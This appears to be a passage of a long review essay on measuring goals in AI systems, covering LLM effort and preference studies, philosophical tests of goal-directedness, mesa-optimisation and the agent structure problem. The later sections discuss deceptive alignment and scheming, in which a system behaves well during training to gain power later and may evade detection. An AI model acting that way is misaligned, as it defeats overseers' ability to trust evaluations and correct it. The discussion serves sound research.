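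No model did the building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly for effort because they built as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o followed a building plan almost perfectly when that was the only task, but they did no better than the others at the full task, so they scored lower for effort. The models ranked in roughly the same order in each task, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly general about them.

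Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement didn't bring it close to its estimated ability. Conversation length didn't fully explain the shortfall either, because the Gemini models generally did better when researchers guided them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when left to organise the task themselves.

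It is less clear that the shortfall is due to a lack of effort. The models may have lacked the ability to organise the task. They nearly always described a sensible approach, but that doesn't prove they could carry it out unaided. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops after one reading may be pursuing brevity very effectively, but the test measures only how well it pursues the goal in the prompt. The scores are also out of date, since all eight models are old and the study left out models trained to reason at length because they kept inventing the environment's replies.

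### Consistent preferences

Instead of giving models a goal, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked what they preferred. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly made 23 models choose between two of them. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick whichever came first. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

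P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model will choose *x* about 79% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

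Developers probably did not intend some of the inferred preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems have emerged in these models and increasingly guide their decisions. Their evidence about decisions comes from open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest inferred utility more than 60% of the time. However, this tests only what models say they would choose, and shows that they answer similar questions consistently in two formats.

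Later work also questions how coherent the preferences are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that *Utility Engineering* treats any remaining inconsistency as random variation. This could hide a pattern. If a model always preferred *x* in one setting and *y* in another, averaging over the settings would make it look indifferent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the statements systematically and checked whether preferences moved steadily in one direction, as they should. It found current models substantially less coherent than earlier work suggests, and recommends scepticism about emergent values until models pass such checks nearly every time. People might not meet such a high standard either, but a utility function that fits one set of questions may clearly fail on slightly different ones.

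*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies the choices models make between real tasks. It reports that Yamin and colleagues (2026) found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. It also cites a study by Huang and colleagues (2026), in which different models stated nearly identical values but often behaved in ways that didn't match them.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

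Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities or adopting different policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so these models also had consistent stated preferences.

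Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. The researchers told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference.

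| Comparison | How often the panel preferred the entry named first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The difference in performance between preferred and dispreferred outcomes was no larger than chance would produce, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Urging the model to do well had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28. Some of that effect may be due to length, since urging also made the essays and reports longer and the judges tended to favour longer entries. But the effect still shows that the models weren't already working as hard as they could for both outcomes.

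Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent stated preferences are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. This seems right as a warning, but the models may not have believed the sponsor's promise, in which case they had no reason to work harder, whatever their preferences. They did produce worse entries for harmful outcomes, so they didn't simply ignore the promise, but training to avoid helping with harmful projects could have produced that result even if they didn't believe the money was real.

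Preferences may also affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Someone who measured only how hard these models work would miss the influence of their preferences on what they recommend.

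## When does a goal explain behaviour?

A goal can predict behaviour perfectly without explaining it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. The toy mouse that always rolls to the right does exactly what it would do if it wanted to be on the right, but no desire makes it roll. When we say that Ruth takes the back road because she wants to catch her train, we mean that her goal predicts her route, but also that it is no accident that the road leads to the station and that she would take another road if it didn't.

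Some philosophers think that a good enough prediction already contains all of this. Others require a particular kind of cause, history or internal process.

### Goals as patterns

We can predict a chess computer's next move by calculating what its circuits will do, by using our knowledge of how its program works, or by assuming that it wants to win and looking for the best move. Dennett, who has written on the subject since *Intentional Systems* (1971), calls these the physical, design and intentional stances. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that he counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it behaves rationally, so we don't have to settle first whether it really has goals.

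Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that goals can be real in the way that a pattern is real, even though they can sound like convenient fictions. A picture might have ten rows of ninety dots, with blocks of ten black dots alternating with blocks of ten white ones. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits. If the pattern takes 50 bits to describe, and a printing fault has changed nine dots that take about 10 bits each to locate, the pattern and its exceptions together take only about 140 bits. The pattern still saves about 120 bits if a quarter of the dots are wrong, because an efficient list of errors then takes about 730 bits, but it saves nothing if half the dots are wrong.

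Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If someone rewrote a picture of bars as a string of letters and digits, we probably wouldn't notice the bars, but the shorter description would still exist.

He applies this to goals using John Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, and in principle one could build a general-purpose computer from these groups. A version that also reproduced itself would need about 10¹³ cells. At a millimetre per cell, it would fill a screen three kilometres wide.

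Suppose a computer built inside a cellular automaton is playing chess against itself. Anyone who knows the automaton's rule can predict the computer perfectly by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realises that it is playing chess can work out its likely next move in their head, though they may be wrong if the program plays badly or stray cells drift in and break the machine. This seems to be the best case for explaining behaviour by goals, because even an observer who knows all the physics can avoid an enormous amount of calculation by assuming that the computer aims for checkmate.

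Dennett also thinks that finding such a pattern means finding a cause. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, and its colour matters less than what passers-by take it to mean. An explanation of the crowd should therefore mention the sign's meaning. A goal also does not have to be written down inside a system to explain the system's behaviour. The principles of aerodynamics explain the shape of a bird's wing, although they are not written anywhere in the wing.

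Suppose Brown and Jones each have a compact account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, but sometimes Brown predicts that she will order steak when Jones predicts lobster. Each is right on some of these occasions, and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett concludes that the patterns they describe may be equally real, with nothing further to determine which captures her true beliefs and desires. Some will find this consequence of the view hard to accept.

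The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such alternatives to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett rejects the comparison because readings on the two scales never conflict. Choosing a utility function's arbitrary zero point and unit is like choosing a temperature scale, but Brown and Jones have a real disagreement. If Dennett is right, a goal can explain behaviour even if another goal also explains it.

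### The observer's ignorance

According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Robert Nozick raised the case of an alien who can calculate every physical cause and effect. The alien doesn't need the intentional stance, so it may seem that goals explain behaviour only for those who know too little. Daniel Filan raises a more practical version of this worry in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. He considers defining an optimiser as a system that we can't usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it nearly optimises something. He objects that this definition fails once we have a program's source code and can calculate what it will do.

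One commenter on his post accepted that agency exists only in the observer's mind. The commenter argued that the bubbles in a pan of boiling water grow, move, split and disappear, rather like bacteria, but we don't think of them as agents because we know how they work. Filan replied that he can fully understand and reproduce a program that runs a standard optimisation algorithm, and it still seems to be optimising.

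Dennett replied to Nozick that the alien would be missing something real. His favourite comparison is with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity and the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost are both only mathematical points, but only the centre of gravity helps to describe real forces. Density and temperature are useful in the same way, as Demski's commenter said of the helium balloon. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) adds that concepts like belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that it is unfair to reject them for lacking a definition that works in every conceivable situation.

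This reply seems to answer the objection about ignorance, since learning more physics doesn't make a useful abstraction false. But the goal of checkmate doesn't provide a much shorter exact description of the game, because the rule and the starting position already determine everything that happens, and together they are far shorter than a record of every step. The goal does save calculation. How much that matters depends on the weight we give to computation, as Orseau and colleagues found with their programs. An alien with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the saving.

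The comparison with density also suggests that a useful summary isn't enough. Density explains the balloon's rise partly because changing its density would change what the balloon does. If we filled it with air, it would stay on the ground. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises accounts based on compression for considering only what a system actually does. Its example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Supposing that the rock wants to stop the water might fit its behaviour, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper also points out that when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short to compress.

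### Reaching a target despite disturbance

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even when disturbed on the way. A satellite doesn't meet this definition because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Colliding billiard balls don't meet it either, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

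The ball in a valley passes, but only weakly, because a barrier can stop it. The bottle cap fails because the water starts inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and because nothing returns any water that gets out. One of Filan's commenters imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on. It would pass if it could put itself back whenever someone removed it.

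A room with a thermostat and a heater passes too, because it returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. A chess engine playing a weaker opponent also passes, because it wins from many different positions, however the opponent replies, and if someone secretly moves one of its pieces, it continues from the new position.

However, the system that passes is the whole one, including the room or the opponent. Filan asked whether his liver optimises his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without a liver. Flint thinks this is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A healthy person and the economy around them may form an optimising system, but we can't in general pick out the part that does the optimising. A growing tree, for instance, doesn't divide into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

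That answer is reasonable for livers and trees, but it doesn't explain Ruth's behaviour. She, her car and the roads form a system that usually ends up with her on the train, and we wanted to know whether her goal explains why she turned round at the closed bridge. Flint describes a property that offers some help, which he calls retargetability. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it take a vase to a different place, whereas no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. It seems natural to look for the goal in the small part that determines the target, but the thermostat also has such a part, its dial. Kenton and colleagues add that it isn't clear how to use retargetability to identify which variables are an agent's decisions, since changing almost anything in a system changes where it is likely to end up.

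### Acting differently if actions had different effects

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues turn this definition into an algorithm for finding agents by experiment.

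In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time, but the ice makes it slip the other way 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The table shows the mouse's chance of getting the cheese, and how the best choice changes when the experimenters alter the ice or the cheese's location.

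| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses left | Cheese if it chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, a further variable that sets how it depends on whatever comes before. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for the cheese is where the cheese usually is. Experimenters can change a mechanism by keeping a new arrangement for many rounds, so that the mouse has time to learn about it.

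1. For each pair of variables, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. This shows that the choice affects the position and the position affects the cheese. It also shows that the mouse's decision rule responds to the ice and to the location of the cheese.
2. Find out which of these responses concern ends and which concern means. Make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it goes. It stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. The cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to disconnect, and the response to its location may concern an end.
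3. Check that the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. Put it on a random square whatever it chooses. Its decision rule stops responding to the location of the cheese, as it should.
4. Label the variables. The choice is a decision, because its rule passes both checks with respect to the cheese. Getting the cheese is the utility that the decision serves. The position is neither.

This procedure can distinguish a means from an end, which maximum entropy goal-directedness could not do for Ruth's train and her concert. If the organisers began broadcasting the concert to her house and she stopped adapting to changes in the train timetable, we could conclude that she wanted to catch the train only to get to the concert.

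The algorithm's labels depend on which variables the model includes. If we leave out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its utility. Kenton and colleagues also consider a learning system in which one component estimates how good each action is and another picks the action with the highest estimate. The algorithm finds two agents with different utilities in a detailed model of this system, but only one agent in a coarser model.

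MacDermott and colleagues raise a more serious problem with the algorithm in *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott helped to write. The algorithm relies on the distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables, but nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. We can draw essentially the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the diagram that includes them. MacDermott and colleagues also consider the method theoretical rather than practical.

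Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm gives the right answer if, among other conditions, every agent responds optimally to every change. The proof therefore assumes that agents are competent, as do most of the methods for inferring goals. A mouse that always avoided cheese would change its decision rule in the same experiments as a mouse that sought it, and would produce the same diagram, so the algorithm can find that a mouse cares about cheese but not whether it wants the cheese or wants to avoid it.

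The ball and the bottle cap fail the causal test, since neither would behave differently if its usual behaviour had a different result. The thermostat also fails because, as Levine's rewiring showed, it would keep turning on an air conditioner in a cold room. But Kenton and colleagues note that its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the "heater" cooled the room, so they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the training process is.

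Whether a goal explains a chess engine's moves depends on how the engine chooses them. If it calculates them from a description of the rules, and we change that description so that stalemate counts as a win, it will start aiming for stalemates. A network that learned its moves in training and no longer changes will keep playing ordinary chess under the new rule.

Including the creation process seems to make the test too easy to pass. If a bottle cap's shape had let water out, its designers would also have changed it, so a cap together with its designers passes the test. The designers' goal explains why the cap has a thread and a seal, but this doesn't make the cap an agent.

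### Selection and history

Some philosophers think that what a thing is for depends on its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an analysis by Wright, in which the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. A bottle cap is there because it keeps liquid in, and a thermostat is there because it controls the temperature. Nobody put the ball in the valley because it would roll to the bottom, so rolling to the bottom is not its function.

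Wright's original analysis is too broad. If a man grips a live electric cable and the current stops him letting go, his hand is there because it conducts electricity, but conducting electricity isn't the hand's function. Neander's version for the parts of organisms requires natural selection. On this version, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped their owners reproduce, and so led selection to favour the genes for that organ.

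This approach can account for failure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Joe's pineal gland may have the function of secreting melatonin even though it is defective and can't secrete any. A thermostat that left the factory with a broken switch is still for controlling the temperature, although the tests based on behaviour would find no such goal in it. But this function explains only why the thermostat is on the wall, not what it does, which is due to the broken switch. Selection can also produce something that pursues a different goal, as when people decide not to have children.

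The best-known objection to the historical account is Swampman, a thought experiment in which molecules in a swamp come together by coincidence to form a human being. A copy of Ruth formed this way could set off for the station and turn round when she found the bridge closed. But no process selected the copy for anything, so on the historical account nothing she does has a purpose.

Demski has to answer this objection because he accepts a related theory of meaning. In *Teleosemantics!*, he argues that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect, which seems to imply that Swampman's thoughts mean nothing. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he responds by distinguishing historical optimisation, which requires a past process of optimisation, from structural optimisation. A thing is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by supposing that it scores highly on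 some purpose. Swampman meets this condition from the moment he comes into existence.

Somewhere in the universe, at some moment, drifting gas will spell out "1+1=2", and the structural view seems to treat this as a meaningful message. Demski thinks we probably can't avoid this by saying that random motion predicts gas better than arithmetic does, because the hypothesis of a meaningful message predicts that patch of gas very well at that moment. He isn't sure, though, that we should consider the patch in isolation. Yudkowsky's accounting might help, because specifying the patch and the moment takes a great many bits, and the gas then drifts apart without doing anything else that the hypothesis predicts. The copy of Ruth keeps acting as we would predict from her goal, so the hypothesis that she has this goal eventually saves more bits than it takes to specify.

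Demski also suggests how the historical view could be defended. He cites David Papineau's argument that a scientific theory need not cover every imaginable case. The theory that water is H₂O, for example, isn't refuted by a story about some other liquid that behaves the same way. And even if Swampman's first thoughts mean nothing, his brain will quickly start to correct them as he looks around, which gives them a history of optimisation. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the discussion, insists that giving up the historical requirement means giving up the theory. Demski regards the choice as open and considers his own discussion too loose for firm conclusions.

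The Swampman case seems to be a strong objection to requiring that a goal have a history before it can explain an action. It would be strange if Ruth's goal explained why she turned round at the bridge but her copy's identical goal did not. Ruth's history explains how she came to have the goal, which is an explanation her copy's goal lacks.

### Looking inside

Filan thinks we should define optimisation by what happens inside a system. He criticises definitions that say a system optimises a goal if the goal is achieved much better than it would be with the system absent or acting randomly. Under this kind of definition, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, since the water would probably escape without it. Filan credits the example to Demski and acknowledges that it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who could say that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of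 the cap than any that treats it as an optimiser.

A man's liver is a harder case because it has no simple description. It gets a high score for the goal of increasing his bank balance, because he would have no income without it and a random replacement would do far worse. If the rest of his body stays the same, hardly any change to the liver would make him richer. Yet it seems more accurate to say that the liver removes toxins and makes proteins. Evolution shaped it to keep people alive, and staying alive helps them to earn money.

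Filan wants a definition that lets someone determine whether a program optimises by inspecting it, without running it. He worries that developers may train an AI system that searches for ways to achieve some goal of its own, and deploy it without realising this. He counts gradient ascent as optimisation because he can see that it improves its objective a little at each step. That reason alone would also make the ball an optimiser, since it keeps getting lower as it rolls down the valley. We could exclude the ball by requiring a search through represented options, as Hubinger and colleagues do. In a later review of his post, Filan said he knew of no definition that met his requirements.

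Internal search doesn't seem necessary for a goal to explain behaviour. A network may play chess well without searching, and the goal of winning will still predict moves that would otherwise take a huge amount of calculation to work out. Search isn't enough either. If someone disconnects a chess program from the board and plays random moves in its place, the program may keep searching for a win, but its goal no longer explains the moves played.

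### Why the verdicts differ

The table applies each test to the behaviour of the object itself, leaving out its designers except in the column about selection.

| | Goal saves work in prediction | Reaches target despite disturbance | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Selected for the effect | Searches internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | Yes, weakly | No | No | No |
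| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Yes, with its room and heater | No | Yes | No |
| Chess engine that searches | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes, if it uses the rules it is given | Yes | Yes |

Flint's test and the historical test give opposite results for the ball and the cap because the tests suit different questions. Flint's account helps to explain why the ball ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. The cap's history explains its shape. Neither explains why something did one thing rather than another, which is what we want to know about Ruth at the bridge. The causal test comes closest to answering that.

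The thermostat is borderline for Dennett because saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour well but is hardly simpler than describing the switch. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests excluding it by using concepts such as belief and desire only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have little in common. The thermostat does not meet this condition because everything it does involves the same switch. Ruth may turn round at a bridge, leave early when there is ice or call a taxi, and these actions have little in common except that they help her to catch her train.

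### Whether a high score is necessary or sufficient

Suppose a chess engine loses every game to a much stronger opponent, just as a random player would. Its results score zero bits of optimisation power. But we can still predict its moves from the goal of winning, it would play differently under different rules, its programmers selected it for winning, and it searches through possible moves. So on every account except Flint's, a goal can explain behaviour without a high score.

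Filan reaches the same conclusion in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapts a type of thought experiment philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they couldn't have avoided it. Suppose a friend is waiting outside Ruth's house, ready to drive her to the station if she doesn't set out on her own. She would catch the train either way, so catching it scores zero bits of optimisation when compared with what would have happened without her efforts. But she does set out on her own, because she wants to catch the train.

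On Flint's account, a high score is necessary in one sense. If the target set contains a thousandth of the configurations in the basin, and the baseline is a configuration chosen at random from the basin, reaching the target scores about 10 bits. Reaching a smaller target set would score higher. The losing chess engine doesn't reach its target, so it fails Flint's test.

A high score isn't enough for a goal to explain behaviour on any of the accounts. A string of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits for the goal of producing exactly that string, but the goal doesn't give a shorter description of the flips, as Dennett's account requires. A satellite may be in a very unusual orbit and still fail Flint's test, because it doesn't return to that orbit after a push. Ruth's copy from the swamp may achieve something extremely unlikely but has no history of selection. Filan's liver scores highly for his bank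 balance but doesn't search for ways to increase it.

An optimisation score doesn't show whether a goal explains the outcome. If one rock in a thousand would fit a pipe, blocking the pipe scores about 10 bits, whether the rock rolled there by accident or a plumber chose it. We can find out which by widening the pipe, because a plumber who wants the water stopped will soon replace the rock with a bigger one.

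## Do these measures capture what alignment theory means by an agent's goal?

Alignment researchers want to know an AI system's goal mainly to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. Some use "goal" to mean an objective that the system represents and uses to choose its actions, while others mean whatever objective best predicts those actions. A capable system may have no single objective of either kind.

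### Objectives inside and outside the system

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish several objectives in cases like their maze with red doors. The base objective is the one training rewards, which in the maze is reaching doors. If training produces a system that itself searches for good plans, they call the system a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Its mesa-objective is whatever it uses to choose between plans. Its behavioural objective is the one it appears to pursue, or more formally the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour.

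Maximum entropy goal-directedness and Kosoy's rule both judge a goal by how well an agent's policy fits or serves it, so both are tests for a behavioural objective. There is a good case for this approach, because it works on systems whose internal workings nobody understands, and because two systems that would do the same thing in every possible situation would affect people in the same way. A Behavioural objective is supported if it correctly predicts what the system does in new situations, and does so better than a rule that mentions no goal.

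One reason to look for a system's goal in its internals is that a mesa-optimiser calculates its actions from its mesa-objective. After training, the base objective no longer influences what the system does, so if its environment changes, we should expect its behaviour to keep serving the mesa-objective. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* takes this approach. It assumes that agents maximise an explicit utility function, on the grounds that many training procedures will probably produce systems that do. The best evidence would come from finding the representation of the objective, changing it, and seeing the system pursue the new objective as competently as the old one.

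These two kinds of objective can differ. The maze agent might search for routes to doors but recognise doors only by their red colour. It would then go to red vases rather than blue doors. Its behavioural objective would be to reach red things, while its mesa-objective would be to reach doors. Teaching it to recognise blue doors would change its behaviour without changing its mesa-objective.

A more worrying difference is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser might understand the base objective and serve it during training only as a means to something else. Everything it did in training would then fit the base objective. Its complete policy would also include what it does after training, but nobody can observe that part in advance.

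### Where the optimisation happens

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a given level of performance requires some minimum amount of optimisation power, which they measure by how many times a search halves the set of possible policies. Training can supply this power by tuning the system's heuristics, or the system can supply it by searching when it acts. A high score for the resulting behaviour doesn't show which of these happened, so it doesn't show whether the system has a mesa-objective.

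They use a simple model to work out when training would favour a system that searches. The training process has *P* bits of optimisation power to spend, and the system will face *N* situations that each need a different policy. It takes *f*(*x*) bits to find a system that can apply *x* bits of its own in every situation. The training process has to divide whatever is left between the situations, so it does best to choose the *x* that maximises

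(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*.

The table uses invented figures, with *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*².

| Number of situations | Best *x* | Bits applied in each situation | Bits without any search by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing with two situations, but with a hundred it is best to use the whole budget to find a system that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but they also give another argument that training can favour search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training process that favours short programs may produce a system that searches, even if it trains on only one maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because stored habits are faster than search.

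These reasons to expect mesa-objectives in some systems don't provide a way to find one. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimiser, partly because networks are hard to interpret and "optimiser" has no precise general definition. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledged that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

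### Clean and messy goals

In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith says that much of this discussion assumes an AI system has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine", which contains its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan. Training could then change the goal without changing the engine. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. He contrasts it with messy goal-directedness, in which apparently purposeful behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that each operate in particular circumstances. In a messy system, it may be impossible to say which parts are final goals and which are means, abilities or beliefs.

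The best argument for expecting clean goals is that people want AI systems that can do many different tasks and deal with new obstacles, and explicit reasoning about means and ends is good for this. Humans can reason this way too, since they can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first try once someone describes it to them.

But much human behaviour is messier. Someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and then take one without having decided to. A bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in another market. Every real system has limited resources and experience of a limited range of situations, so Carlsmith expects AI systems at roughly human level, and perhaps somewhat above it, to rely partly on such habits.

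He illustrates what this could mean with two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing the tasks efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will handle the animals less roughly and be distracted by his own distress. Bob's compassion is part of what he wants and also affects what he can do.

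This is a problem for measures that separate effort from ability, such as Everitt and colleagues', because they would not show that Bob is doing his best to move the animals even though he hates it. If we estimated his ability from how well he moves crates, we would conclude that he wasn't really trying to move the animals. If we estimated it from how well he moves animals, we would conclude that he was trying hard but had little ability.

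We would have evidence of messy goals if a system pursued its apparent goal well in familiar conditions but stopped when conditions changed slightly, or if attempts to change its goal also damaged its abilities. A behavioural measure could still give such a system a high score. The goal it identified would then be a summary of many separate habits, and might no longer describe the system's behaviour where those habits fail. Carlsmith's example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts to many situations in ways that help it win, but is brittle in other respects.

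Carlsmith doesn't think his distinction is fully clear. Even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that have no goals of their own, so whether a system looks messy may depend on how closely we look. He thinks systems lie on a spectrum, with humans probably somewhere in the middle. He adds that messiness doesn't guarantee safety, since humans seek power too. Messiness matters more for predictions about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. A scheming system must be ready to stop behaving well when its plan calls for it, which seems to require a cleaner kind of goal than being helpful does.

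### From behaviour to structure

We could infer much more about an agent's internal structure from behavioural measures if agent-like behaviour always came from an agent-like structure. *Agent structure problem* calls this a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces it, within agent foundations, to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) discusses a version that is directly about optimisation. The conjecture is that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process, and that this probability approaches 1 as the system's size or optimisation power increases.

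Wentworth defines a search process as a part of a system that accepts a wide range of problems and returns plans for solving them. It must also be a module, meaning that the rest of the system interacts with it only by giving it problems and receiving plans. Proving that a system behaves as if it had such parts would not be enough to show that it has them.

The obvious counterexample is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. For any agent that acts for a limited time, some table behaves identically without a model, a search or a goal. Garrabrant didn't consider this a direct counterexample, because it may be impossible to produce such a table without using an agent to work out the entries. His fuller conjecture allows the agent-like structure to be in the program, in its history or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. That may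 well be true, but it is less useful, because we want to know what the system itself will do when it encounters something that isn't in the table.

Another reply is that the table would be too big. If there are two possible observations at each step, a table needs 1,024 rows to cover every sequence of 10 observations and more than 10¹⁵ to cover every sequence of 50. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) turns this into a test. Suppose that a program has given the right answers to *N* different inputs, and that all the inputs and outputs are different from each other. A table would have to store 2*N* distinct entries. Even with the best possible compression, each entry takes log₂(2*N*) bits, so the whole table takes at least

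2*N* × log₂(2*N*) bits.

If we know the program is only 1,000 bits long, 71 correct answers are enough to show that it isn't a lookup table, because the table alone would take about 1,015 bits.

The post describes its result as very weak. The program may still be calculating another function that agrees with ours on the inputs we tried. Commenters also objected that most real programs are partly tables and partly algorithms. For example, a program might divide a number by ten and then look up the remainder in a short list. The post's reply was that this program isn't just a table, because taking the remainder captures something about the function. That seems right, but a network made of many small tables and shortcuts could also pass the test, and this is roughly what Carlsmith means by a messy system.

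Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sketches a theorem that would go further:

1. Run every candidate program for a time *t* in a varied collection of environments. Variety matters because a program that just follows the left-hand wall can solve every maze without loops.
2. Keep the programs whose performance is within some margin ε of the ideal.
3. Discard those with descriptions longer than some limit *L*, which removes the lookup tables. The limit must leave room for at least one real agent, since very short programs can't perform well.
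4. Give each remaining program a degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent with a world model, a planner and a representation of its values.

Altair hopes to find a function *f* such that

agent structure ≥ *f*(*L*, *t*, ε),

with *f* approaching 1 as the programs run for longer, perform better and have less room. Someone could then work out the minimum amount of agent structure in a trained network from its size, its running time and its results. But Altair says that this isn't yet even a conjecture, because most of the terms have no definition. In particular, nobody has said how to measure agent structure. He allows that some programs might perform perfectly without any, and would find a proof of that equally exciting.

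Even if someone proved the theorem, it might not identify the goal. Altair notes that a program may score well on one utility function while trying to increase a different but similar one, as the maze agent might with doors and red things. He also told a commenter that the method wouldn't detect an agent hidden inside a larger program if that agent had no effect on performance during the test. A deceptively aligned system might contain such an objective.

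### Entangled systems

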